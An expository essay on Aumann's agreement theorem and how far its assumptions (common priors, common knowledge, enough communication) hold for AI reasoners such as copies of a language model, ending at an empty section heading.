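# Whether AI reasoners with limited computing power and a shared prior must agree

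## What Aumann's theorem says and what it assumes

Aumann's agreement theorem, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976, gives conditions under which two reasoners must hold the same opinion. They start with the same probabilities, called priors, and follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each sees different evidence and then judges how likely some event is. If the two resulting probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each reasoner knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the probabilities must be equal. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, summarized this as "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree." He published the result with "some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right framework is in place.

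A reasoner here is anything that forms and revises probability estimates, including a person, a program or a trained model. One AI system may contain several reasoners, each a subsystem with its own data and computing budget. Whether these subsystems would come to agree depends on which of the theorem's conditions they meet, and some conditions are easy to miss in a one-line summary of the theorem.

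### Two reasoners and a coin

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two reasoners, here called Alice and Bob, want to know the probability that the next toss will come up heads. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. These shared starting probabilities are their common prior.

Each now makes one toss in private. Alice gets heads and Bob gets tails. Using Bayes' rule, Alice revises her probability to 2/3 and Bob revises his to 1/3. (Alice's figure is the average of x² over all biases x, which is 1/3, divided by the average of x, which is 1/2.) These revised probabilities are their posteriors.

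Suppose Alice and Bob tell each other only these two numbers. If each knows that the other had exactly one toss, Alice can infer from Bob's 1/3 that his toss was tails, and Bob can infer from Alice's 2/3 that hers was heads. Both now know that there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

In Aumann's harder version of the case, each reasoner gets four tosses, and neither knows how many the other had. Alice sees three heads and a tail, and Bob sees a head and three tails. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Alice can no longer tell whether Bob's 1/3 rests on one toss or four. Both should revise somewhat, though it isn't obvious that they will reach the same number. They can keep announcing their revised numbers and revising again, and Aumann's result implies that this continues until the numbers are equal. To see why, we need a way to write down everything that each of them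 might have seen.

### Partitions and posteriors in symbols

A state of the world, ω, is a description of everything relevant, and Ω is the set of all states. The common prior π gives each state a probability. An event E is the set of states in which it happens.

Alice's evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a set of several states that she cannot tell apart. The sets it could leave her with do not overlap, and together they cover Ω. These sets are the cells of her information partition. In the one-toss version of the coin story, a state lists Alice's toss, Bob's toss and the next toss, so there are eight states. Alice's partition has two cells of four states each, one for heads on her toss and one for tails. Bob's partition divides the same eight states by his own toss.

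Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, write P(ω) for the cell of one reasoner's partition that contains ω, and Q(ω) for the other's. With P for Alice and Q for Bob, the posteriors for E are

a(ω) = π(E ∩ P(ω)) / π(P(ω)) and b(ω) = π(E ∩ Q(ω)) / π(Q(ω)).

Alice takes the states she still considers possible and calculates the share of their prior probability that lies in E. She knows E at ω if her whole cell P(ω) lies inside E.

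### What common knowledge requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student arrives knowing this, which makes it mutual knowledge, but each may think that she alone knows it. Then one student mentions it aloud. Now everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. The students have learned nothing new about the instructor, only about what the others know.

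Partitions reduce the endless list of conditions for common knowledge to a finite procedure. The procedure starts with Alice's cell P(ω) and adds every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, since Alice cannot rule out that Bob is in one of those. It then adds every cell of Alice's that overlaps the enlarged set, and continues alternating until the set stops growing. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions. Each step corresponds to one more "knows that". For example, Alice knows that Bob knows E exactly when every cell of Bob's that overlaps P(ω) lies inside E.

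The finished set, written M(ω), is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. The sets M(ω) form a partition called the meet, which is the finest common coarsening of P and Q. An event E is common knowledge at ω if M(ω) lies inside E.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior π that gives every state positive probability. Suppose also that, at the true state ω, it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for the event E is a and Bob's is b. Then a = b.

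For the proof, let M be the cell of the meet that contains ω. Alice's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals a at every state in M. M is a union of Alice's cells P₁, P₂ and so on, and each satisfies π(E ∩ Pⱼ) = a · π(Pⱼ). Adding these equations gives π(E ∩ M) = a · π(M), so a is the probability of E given M. M is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same argument shows that b is the probability of E given M, and therefore a = b.

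The proof doesn't depend on what the evidence was or how similar the two bodies of evidence were. Oddly, it also implies that once both opinions are common knowledge, each equals the opinion of an onlooker who shares the prior and knows only M, which is what is already common knowledge. Alice may have a great deal of private evidence, but her probability is the same as if she knew only M.

### Knowing the other's opinion is not enough

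Aumann showed with a four-state example that the theorem fails if Alice and Bob merely know each other's posteriors. States 1 to 4 are equally likely. Alice's partition is {1,2}, {3,4} and Bob's is {1,2,3}, {4}. The event E is {1,4}, and the true state is 1.

Alice's cell is {1,2}. One of its two states is in E, so her posterior is 1/2. Bob's cell is {1,2,3}, and his posterior is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's posterior because his cell is {1,2,3} in both states she considers possible. Bob knows Alice's because hers is 1/2 in every state. Their posteriors differ even though each knows the other's.

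Bob does not know that Alice knows his opinion. He cannot rule out state 3, where Alice's cell would be {3,4} and she would not know whether he held 1/3 or 1. Since {1,2} overlaps {1,2,3}, which overlaps {3,4}, M is the whole of Ω. Bob's posterior is not constant on M, because it is 1/3 in states 1 to 3 and 1 in state 4, so the summing step of the proof, which needs a single value, fails for him. His average over M, with three quarters of the weight on 1/3 and one quarter on 1, is 1/2, the same as Alice's constant posterior.

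### Letting them talk

Now let Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current posteriors. After each announcement the listener throws out every state in which the speaker would have given a different number. This is the revision rule in *Rational Dialogues*, and it splits the listener's cells:

| Announcement | Alice's partition afterwards | Bob's partition afterwards | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior |
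|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,2,3}, {4} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,2,3}, {4} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | {1,2,3}, {4} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Alice's first announcement of 1/2 gives Bob no information, because she would have made it in every state. Bob's 1/3 rules out state 4, which Alice had already excluded, so her posterior stays at 1/2. In state 3, however, she would now know the state exactly and would announce 0. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Bob can rule out state 3, which leaves him with {1,2} and a posterior of 1/2, matching Alice's.

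Before anyone spoke, Alice's opinion was common knowledge and Bob's was not. After Bob's announcement, his opinion was common knowledge but Alice's no longer was, because M had shrunk to {1,2,3} and her opinion was not constant on it. An announcement makes the speaker's opinion at that moment common knowledge, but the listener may revise their own opinion on hearing it. Both current opinions are common knowledge only when another round would change neither of them, and the theorem then applies. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that every such conversation reaches this point if the partitions are finite.

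They reached agreement by each treating the other's number as a clue to what the other must have seen. Splitting the difference would have given 5/12. A LessWrong forum post reviewing the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, contrasts this process with haggling in a market. Two programs that average their estimates will also agree, but the theorem doesn't explain their agreement.

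A reasoner who repeats 1/2 after hearing 1/3 may be reasoning correctly, but can easily look stubborn to someone who reads only the transcript of such a conversation. In their 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that any finite exchange of opinions, however erratic, could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, unless one side announces 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. A short record of two AI models failing to converge is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they violate the theorem's conditions.

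### Assumptions inside the model

The phrase "same priors, common knowledge of posteriors" leaves out many assumptions built into the partitions and the prior. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, list four structural assumptions of the classical theorem: a common prior, information partitions, positive probability for the relevant cells, and a definition of knowledge based on the partitions.

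Without the assumption of positive probability, two reasoners with the same prior can disagree completely, as an example from Yang and Brandenburger shows. There are four states, a to d, and both reasoners start out certain of d. The true state is b. Alice learns that the state is b or c, and Bob learns that it is a, b or c. Their prior gave both of these events probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, and the prior gives them no guidance. Alice settles on b and Bob settles on c, so she assigns b probability 1 and he assigns it 0. Each is certain of the other's answer, certain that the other is certain of theirs, and so on. Yang and Brandenburger also recover agreement from weaker conditions, without a prior shared over the whole state space. Their main requirement is that the two reasoners assign the same probabilities given the smallest event around the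 true state that both could receive as information.

Representing evidence as a partition also requires strong assumptions about the reasoners. Alice's cell always contains the true state, so her evidence is never false. She always knows which cell she is in, so she is never unsure what her evidence is. And because the model contains only one prior and one rule for updating, both reasoners know the prior and the rule, know that the other knows them, and so on. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four facts that the model implicitly assumes are common knowledge: which prior the reasoners share, that both update on it by Bayes' rule, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that both update only on truths. For each, Lederman builds cases in which the fact holds but is not common knowledge, and the two reasoners openly disagree. This matters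 for real systems because giving two programs the same prior is much easier than making that fact common knowledge between them.

Exact common knowledge is also hard to achieve over an unreliable channel, but a little noise about what the other reasoner thinks allows only limited disagreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) defines an approximate version of common knowledge with two tolerances. A claim is nearly common knowledge on an event B if each reasoner can recognise B up to a small error, measured as a fraction δ of B's probability, and if the claim holds on all but a fraction ε of B. When it is nearly common knowledge that the two posteriors lie in certain intervals, the gap between them has an upper bound that depends only on δ, ε and the widths of the intervals. When both tolerances are zero, the definition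 reduces to ordinary common knowledge.

### Questions to ask about a real pair

People new to the theorem tend to explain disagreement by bias, ambiguous words, or arguing for sport. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that a common prior rules out several of these explanations, because it already covers every way of parsing an ambiguous sentence and weighing the evidence. Five questions remain, and the four-state pair shows what goes wrong when the answer to any of them is no.

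1. Do they have the same prior? Suppose Bob gives state 1 twice the weight of each other state, and both of them know it. They open in agreement, at 1/2 each. The same three-step conversation then leaves Alice at 1/2 and Bob at 2/3, and nothing either could announce will move the other.

2. Do they know enough about each other? Bob learned from Alice's second 1/2 only because he knew what she would have thought in state 3, and knew that she had heard him. Aumann regarded common knowledge of the partitions as no real restriction, since a full description of a state includes who learns what in it. That holds inside the model. An actual subsystem may have little idea what kind of data another one has seen.

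3. Do they exchange enough messages? If the conversation stops after two announcements, Alice and Bob stay at 1/2 and 1/3.

4. Can they do the computation? For every state still in play, Bob has to work out what Alice would have said. Four states are easy. But n yes-or-no facts make 2ⁿ states, and Aaronson's example of n = 10,000 is plainly beyond direct calculation. Errors belong here too. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic mistakes in working out posteriors, and someone with that suspicion has a reason not to move.

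5. Are the reports honest, and does each side trust them? If Bob thinks that Alice would say 1/2 whatever she had seen, her repetition tells him nothing and he should stay at 1/3.

None of the five assumptions concerns what Alice and Bob want. Aumann's model contains states, a prior and partitions, but no preferences, and its conclusion is about the probability of an event. Two reasoners can agree that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of working and still disagree about whether to carry it out, because they value the outcome differently. Two subsystems with exactly the same goal can also disagree about how to achieve it while they assign different probabilities to an action's success. A shared goal is a separate assumption. It may give the two sides a reason to report honestly, but it does not give them the same prior, or the messages and computing power needed to use one.

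## Checking that the reasoners share a prior and know that they do

When Bob gave state 1 twice the weight of the other states, he ended the conversation with a probability of 2/3 and Alice with 1/2, and no further message could have made them agree. So the first thing to check about any two reasoners is whether they have the same prior. This is hard because nobody can observe a prior directly, and economists and philosophers still disagree about whether rational people need to share one.

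### The debate over common priors

Aumann defends the shared prior assumption by arguing that rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (Aumann 1998, quoted by Lederman). In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) add that we would find it disturbing if two jurors reached different verdicts because of personal traits that had nothing to do with the crime.

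Cowen and Hanson also apply the shared-prior assumption to the parts of a single mind, which resemble the subsystems of one AI system. The specialised parts of a mind cannot share all their information, so we tolerate the conflicting answers that result. Conflicts that come from different priors seem much less tolerable, because if every part could have an arbitrary prior at every moment, almost any sequence of statements by one person would count as rational.

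At the other extreme, some theorists treat a prior like a taste. On this view, no prior is more rational than another, so two people whose priors differ have no mistake to correct.

A common prior alone does not rule out public disagreement, as Lederman's examples later in this section show. The economist Stephen Morris's well-known 1995 argument against common priors therefore fails. Morris argued that people with a common prior could never publicly disagree, however different their information. Since apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, he concluded that the assumption of a common prior must be wrong.

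Another objection is that the prior may not describe beliefs that anyone ever held. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann relied on a common prior to argue that players who take the Bayesian view will end up in equilibrium. Gul replied in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted in 2023) that such a model can be read in two ways. It may encode what each person believes now, including beliefs about the other's beliefs. In that case no one ever held the prior, and Gul concludes that an assumption about it has no clear meaning. Or the prior may describe a real stage before anyone had information, a reading he calls "distinctively non-Bayesian."

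In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) responded to Gul's objection by restating the assumption as a condition on people's present beliefs. I think that is the right approach for people, and the tests below use it. The objection is weaker for software, since two copies of a program really were identical before they received different inputs.

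### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

A reasoner gets her prior from a source such as genes, upbringing or a programmer. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that her beliefs about that source limit which prior she can rationally keep.

An ordinary model cannot express such beliefs, because each reasoner's prior is the same in every state. Hanson therefore builds a larger model in which a state also specifies who has which prior. A pre-prior, written q, is a probability distribution over these larger states. It represents what a reasoner would have believed before finding out which priors she and the others had received. Hanson's pre-rationality condition for reasoner i is

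qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

If a reasoner starts from her pre-prior and learns everyone's priors, she should arrive at the probabilities in her own prior. So once she knows her own prior, the others' priors give her no further information about the event E. She must believe that her own prior varies with the truth, and that other people's priors vary with it only to the extent that they vary with hers.

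Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them thinks a finite universe would be just as likely had the two received each other's priors, the condition makes their priors equal on that question. To keep disagreeing, each must think that his own prior tracks the size of the universe in a way that the other's does not. Ordinary genetic inheritance does not support this, because it is symmetric between siblings and does not depend on cosmology. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarizes the belief a dissenter needs as "my prior had special origins."

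The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a counterexample by Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect other coins to land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The robot can satisfy Hanson's condition only by believing that the programmer's coin is correlated with all the others. It has no reason to believe that, so it violates the condition without breaking any law of probability.

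The post's author shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with this robot, but objects that Hanson gives it no method for repairing itself. Hanson says that people who learn about a genetic accident should move towards the average of their species, but he doesn't derive this from his condition on pre-priors. It is also unclear why that condition should bind a reasoner who has never had a pre-prior. Hanson answered in the comments that researchers can collect constraints on rationality one at a time, without first having a complete procedure for becoming rational.

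The argument makes it awkward to keep a prior you know to be an accident, but it doesn't show that any two actual reasoners share a prior. Two subsystems whose training differed only in its random starting point could be in the robot's position. They might know that the difference between them is noise and still have no way to remove it.

### Testing present beliefs with a bet

Reasoners who start with different priors need not disagree. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* gives an example with eight states. One player starts with probability 1/9 on each of the first six states and 1/6 on each of the last two. The other starts with 1/16 on each of the first four and 3/16 on each of the last four. The first player then learns whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4} or {5,6,7,8}. Each player now considers all the states in the set they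 learned equally likely. These are the beliefs they would have if both had started with 1/8 on every state, so Aumann's theorem applies to them.

The question is therefore whether the reasoners' present beliefs could have come from a single prior. This can be tested exactly in finite models, where a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet on which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof of this result, which Samet credits to Morris and to Yossi Feinberg.

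The proof for two people is geometric. Alice has one posterior distribution for each of her cells. Any weighted average of these distributions is a prior that would have led to them, so her possible priors form a convex set. Bob's possible priors form another. A common prior is a point in both sets. If the sets don't meet, a plane separates them. This plane defines a payment for each state, and the average payment is positive under every prior in Alice's set and negative under every prior in Bob's. If Bob makes these payments to Alice, both expect to profit. If the sets do meet, no such payments exist, because their average under the shared prior would have to be both positive and negative.

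The four-state pair gives an example of such a bet when Bob puts double weight on state 1. Alice's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and Bob's are {1,2,3} and {4}.

| True state | Alice's probability for it | Bob's probability for it | Payment from Bob to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

Alice expects to gain 1/2 whichever cell she is in. Bob expects to gain 1/4 in his larger cell (4 × 1/2 − 5 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/4) and 1 in state 4. Each therefore expects a profit in every state, and this is common knowledge. Yet when the true state is 1, both begin the conversation by assigning probability 1/2 to the event {1,4}, so agreement on one question is poor evidence of a common prior.

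Hellman's *Countable spaces and common priors* gives a check that can be quicker than finding a suitable bet. It uses loops that start at any state, move from state to state within the reasoners' cells, and return to the start. Each step has a ratio, which is the probability that the reasoner whose cell is used gives to the current state, divided by the probability they give to the next one. If every state has positive probability, a common prior exists exactly when the ratios around every loop multiply to 1. Here, Alice considers states 1 and 2 equally likely, while Bob considers state 1 twice as likely as state 2. Going from state 1 to state 2 by Alice's ratio and back by Bob's gives 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so they have no common prior.

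*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives another check, which uses what each reasoner expects the other to think. One sequence starts with Alice's probability for {1,4}, followed by Bob's expectation of that number, then Alice's expectation of Bob's expectation, and so on. Alice's probability is 1/2 in every state, so this sequence stays at 0.5. A second sequence starts with Bob's probability, which is 1/2 in his larger cell and 1 in state 4. Alice's expectation of it is 1/2 in one of her cells and 3/4 in the other, and the sequence converges to 0.6 as the expectations continue to alternate. If Alice and Bob had a common prior, both sequences would converge to the same limit, for this event and every other.

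Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, found that whether two reasoners could have a common prior by luck depends on how finely their partitions divide the states. If their cells link all the states together and there is one more cell in total than there are states, any beliefs they might hold are compatible with a common prior. With fewer cells, compatible beliefs are rare, and an arbitrarily small change in someone's probabilities can destroy the common prior. Alice and Bob have four cells and four states, so they are one cell short. If Bob could also tell state 1 from states 2 and 3, no prior he chose could produce the bet above.

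Alice and Bob always have too few cells when any signal Alice might receive can occur together with any signal Bob might receive. This is true in many practical cases, so one shouldn't assume a common prior without a reason, such as a shared origin.

Questioning the reasoners may also fail to reveal that they lack a common prior. Suppose an auditor asks Alice what she believes, what she thinks Bob believes, what she thinks Bob thinks she believes, and so on, stopping after some number of levels. Lipman (2003) proved that however many levels the auditor chooses, a model with a common prior can match all the answers. The proof assumes only that it is common knowledge that nobody's beliefs, at any level, rule out the truth. The betting test can refute a common prior because it uses the whole model, including what is common knowledge in it.

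### When the priors nearly match

Exact equality is easily broken, but a small difference between priors permits only a small disagreement. To measure the difference, Hellman uses the prior in Alice's set and the prior in Bob's set that are closest to each other. The prior distance δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that these two priors give to the same event. If Alice's and Bob's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors differ by at most δ.

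This follows from the summing step in the proof of Aumann's theorem. When Alice's posterior is common knowledge, every prior in her set gives the event that same probability, and likewise for Bob. So their posteriors differ by the same amount as the two closest priors, which is at most δ.

A similar limit applies to bets. If neither reasoner can win or lose more than 1, they cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain more than δ. Hellman points out that if δ is below one in a billion, they might have to risk billions of dollars for each to expect to gain more than a few pennies.

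Talking can increase the prior distance δ, as it does for Alice and Bob. Before they talk, the closest priors are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) for Alice and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for Bob, so δ is 0.1. After they talk, it is common knowledge that the state is 1 or 2. Alice gives these states 1/2 each, while Bob gives them 2/3 and 1/3, so the distance is now 1/6, which is exactly the size of their remaining disagreement. Hellman proved that new information can never increase the prior distance of a whole model, but the distance can grow within the part of the model the reasoners are in. Alice and Bob's priors differed only on states 1 and 2, and ruling out the other two states made that difference larger.

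### Do two copies of one model share a prior?

A trained language model's weights are a large set of numbers that determine the probability it gives to each possible continuation of a text. Two copies with the same weights give the same probabilities when given the same text, apart from small differences caused by hardware rounding. This does not by itself show that the weights are a common prior, or that any difference between the copies' texts is a difference in evidence.

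That conclusion requires more than identical weights, because a fixed rule for turning texts into probabilities need not give conditional probabilities that all come from one distribution. Suppose a model gives a claim probability 0.5 before reading a report. The report can take only two forms, and the model would move to 0.8 after one and 0.7 after the other. No prior could produce these numbers, because 0.5 would have to be a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.7. Now suppose only one of two copies reads the report, and they can trade a ticket priced at 0.6 that pays 1 if the claim is true. The informed copy expects to gain at least 0.1 by buying the ticket and the uninformed copy expects to gain 0.1 by selling it, so by the betting test the copies have no common prior, even though they are identical.

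Even copies that update correctly may in effect have different priors, depending on how they came to differ. Facts in a prompt are evidence, but an instruction to be sceptical or to play a cautious reviewer may change a copy's estimates without giving it any evidence about the world, much as a different prior would. An observation stored in memory can also serve as evidence, whereas a stored conclusion may mix evidence with the effects of an earlier prompt, and another copy cannot easily separate them.

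Later training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights themselves. Cowen and Hanson say that, by the usual standard, a person's later self should believe what the earlier self would have believed given the new facts. This amounts to the two selves sharing a prior. Fine-tuning meets this standard only if it changes the probabilities as Bayes' rule would, and nothing guarantees that, especially when the training rewards a style or a level of caution. Two models fine-tuned from the same original therefore have a common history, but their present beliefs may fit no common prior, which would make them the reverse of Hellman's eight-state players.

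Experiments on single models can test part of this. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. This is the martingale property, and the model in the example above violated it. According to Cowen and Hanson, the property implies that in a conversation, Mary should not be able to tell John whether his next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she has just announced.

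Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of the martingale property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink as it should have with more data. However, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that with biased coins, models often started with a poor prior but followed Bayes' rule fairly closely as the flips accumulated.

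Less tidy questions seem to be harder. *Martingale Score* (He and colleagues, 2025) studied forecasting, questions about values, and reviews of academic papers. Further reasoning often pushed a model further in the direction it already leaned, so its current opinion predicted how it would revise that opinion. Training may help. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, 2025), models inferred a user's preferences from a series of flight choices. They improved little after the first round, but did much better once trained to imitate a Bayesian program.

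These studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they provide little evidence about the size of the errors today. But they show that updating can fail even when the weights stay fixed. I would trust identical weights to act as a common prior much more for coin flips than for judgments about a research plan.

### Sharing a prior without knowing it

A common prior may not be enough, because the theorem also requires common knowledge of the prior and of how both reasoners learn from evidence. In most of Lederman's counterexamples, the reasoners share a prior and update on it correctly in the true state, but they can still disagree because of states that someone only considers possible.

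One of these examples, with Lederman's characters renamed Alice and Bob, has six states. Alice's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and Bob's are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Alice's prior gives every state 1/6. Bob's prior is the same if the true state is 1, 2 or 3, but if it is 4, 5 or 6, his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others. The event E is {2,4,6}. The true state is 1, so Alice and Bob in fact have the same prior.

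Each of Alice's cells contains one even number and one odd number, so her probability for E is always 1/2. In {1,2,3}, Bob's is 1/3. In {4,5,6}, his other prior gives (1/9 + 1/9) / (6/9), which is also 1/3. Because their opinions are 1/2 and 1/3 in every state, both opinions are common knowledge, yet Alice and Bob disagree.

Bob knows that he and Alice share a prior, but he cannot rule out state 3. In that state, Alice would consider state 4 possible and would therefore think that Bob might have the other prior. If Bob had the uniform prior in every state, his probability for E in {4,5,6} would be 2/3. In state 3, Alice would then not know his opinion, so it would not be common knowledge and the theorem would not apply.

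Two AI reasoners could share a prior without it being common knowledge that they do. For example, two copies of a model may have the same weights, while the first copy thinks the second might think that an engineer has fine-tuned one of them.

Telling both copies that they have the same weights may not solve the problem. Lederman gives another example in which it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, but not which prior it is. They still openly disagree, with one assigning a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/2. He can extend the example so that both know which prior it is, both know that they both know it, and so on up to any chosen finite number of levels, and the disagreement remains. Two copies could be in a similar position if each knew that they came from the same release but not which one.

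Doubts about the other side's reasoning have the same effect. In one of Lederman's cases, Diotima updates correctly in the true state but would have updated badly in some other states, and she and Arnheim openly disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3. In another, Clarisse judges the size of a distant rectangle by eye and does not always know exactly what she knows. She gives a particular claim about the rectangle probability 1/2, while Walter, who knows how the experiment works but hasn't seen the rectangle, gives it 5/8.

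In his simplest and most intuitive example, one person is certain of a truth and the other thinks the first might be mistaken. Neither believes anything false, yet they can openly disagree for as long as the doubt remains.

These examples undercut Morris's argument because they show that public disagreement between rational people does not prove that their priors differ. Likewise, if two programs disagree, an engineer would have to check what each believes about the other's weights, updating and data before concluding that their priors differ.

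### Nearly common knowledge and lost messages

Real reasoners are rarely certain about each other. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out how much this matters by replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least p. Suppose that whenever an event B happens, each reasoner gives probability at least p to B and at least p to some claim. Then the claim is common p-belief when B happens. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

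Monderer and Samet proved that if two reasoners with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later reduced the bound to 1 − p. At a confidence level p of 99 per cent, their posteriors can therefore differ by at most one percentage point.

The smaller bound has a short proof. Let x be the prior probability of the event E given B, and let S be the union of Alice's cells that overlap B. Her posterior is a in each of these cells, so E has probability a given S. At least a fraction p of S's probability lies inside B, and a fraction x of B's probability lies inside E, so a is at least px. The same reasoning applied to the complement of E shows that a is at most px + (1 − p). Bob's posterior lies between the same two limits, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

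Cowen and Hanson conclude from results of this kind that if John and Mary each see only a small chance that the other is dishonest, has misheard or uses words differently, their disagreement must also be small.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game shows that unreliable messages can prevent even this weaker kind of common knowledge. Suppose a new situation arises with probability 0.2, and only Alice can see whether it has. If it has, her computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, so the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each message has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost. Alice and Bob each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

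Suppose Alice's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message was lost, which had a chance of 0.05, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation was lost, which had a chance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. So it is slightly more likely that Bob received nothing. The same comparison applies after every later message, so the last message a computer sent is always more likely than not to have been lost. As a result, the new situation never becomes common p-belief for any p above 1/2, even after a thousand confirmations.

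In Rubinstein's game, Alice and Bob both gain if they switch to a new plan together in the new situation, but anyone who switches alone loses more than they would have gained by switching together. Bob will not switch if he has received nothing, because the old situation probably still holds. Alice will not switch after sending one message, because Bob has probably received nothing. Bob will not switch after sending one confirmation, because it has probably failed to reach Alice. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If Alice sticks to the old plan in the old situation, the only equilibrium is one in which neither ever switches.

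The two coordinate their beliefs about the situation much better than their actions. They disagree only if the new situation has arisen and the first message got lost, which happens 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.05). In every other case, either both are certain of the new situation or both consider it very unlikely. Cowen and Hanson explain that a small doubt has only a proportionate effect on a probability, but it can change a decision when a mistake would do serious harm. So two subsystems with a lossy connection may agree almost perfectly about whether a plan would work and still be unable to carry it out together.

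## Counting the messages needed to agree

Even with a known common prior and a reliable channel, two reasoners must exchange enough messages to reach agreement. Alice and Bob needed three announcements to agree about an event in a world of four states. Most real questions involve far more states, and the number of messages needed for exact agreement can grow with the amount each side knows. The number needed for approximate agreement has a limit that doesn't depend on how much either side knows.

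### Why the conversation must end

Alice and Bob's conversation, in which they took turns announcing their exact estimates, follows the standard protocol. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this protocol must end in agreement if there are finitely many states. This is because each informative announcement splits at least one of the listener's cells, and a partition of finitely many states can be split only finitely many times. Eventually, two consecutive announcements, one from each side, will split nothing.

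The conversation is then over, since neither partition has changed and each side would only repeat itself. Alice's estimate is constant within each of her own cells, and it is also constant within each of Bob's because her announcement split none of them. It is therefore constant on the whole cell of the meet, which makes it common knowledge. The same holds for Bob's estimate, so the two are equal by Aumann's theorem.

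This argument allows very long conversations. If Alice and Bob each know 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a trillion states, and counting the possible splits rules out only conversations of several trillion announcements. The announcements may also show no sign of progress along the way. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which one person says c and the other says d for n rounds before the second switches to c. Pawlowitsch and colleagues extend the convergence result to noisy messages, but there the reasoners may reach approximate agreement only in the limit.

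### Settling for approximate agreement

Aaronson proved that the amount of communication needed to come close to agreement cannot explain why honest, rational friends disagree. Weeks earlier, in *How Long Until We Get Along?* (2004), he had thought it could. He asked whether two people who each know n bits might have to exchange nearly n bits, which would be too many for friends who "don't have their entire lives to talk to each other."

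His result applies to any quantity f between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event or the share of tests that a program will pass. Two reasoners (ε, δ)-agree at some step if the states in which their estimates of f differ by more than ε have a total probability of at most δ under the common prior.

Aaronson proved that the standard protocol brings any two reasoners with a common prior to (ε, δ)-agreement within 1/(δε²) messages. To agree within 0.1 with probability 95 per cent, they need at most 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 messages, however much evidence each side holds. Halving ε quadruples the limit, and halving δ doubles it. In Aaronson's example, two people estimating sea-level rise would need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4.

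The limit is surprising because, for most tasks that combine two people's information, the amount of communication needed depends on how much they know. If f is a random function of Alice's n bits and Bob's n bits, they need to exchange about n bits to estimate its value even to within 0.1. Agreeing takes less communication because their shared estimate doesn't have to be close to the true value.

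### The proof with squared estimates

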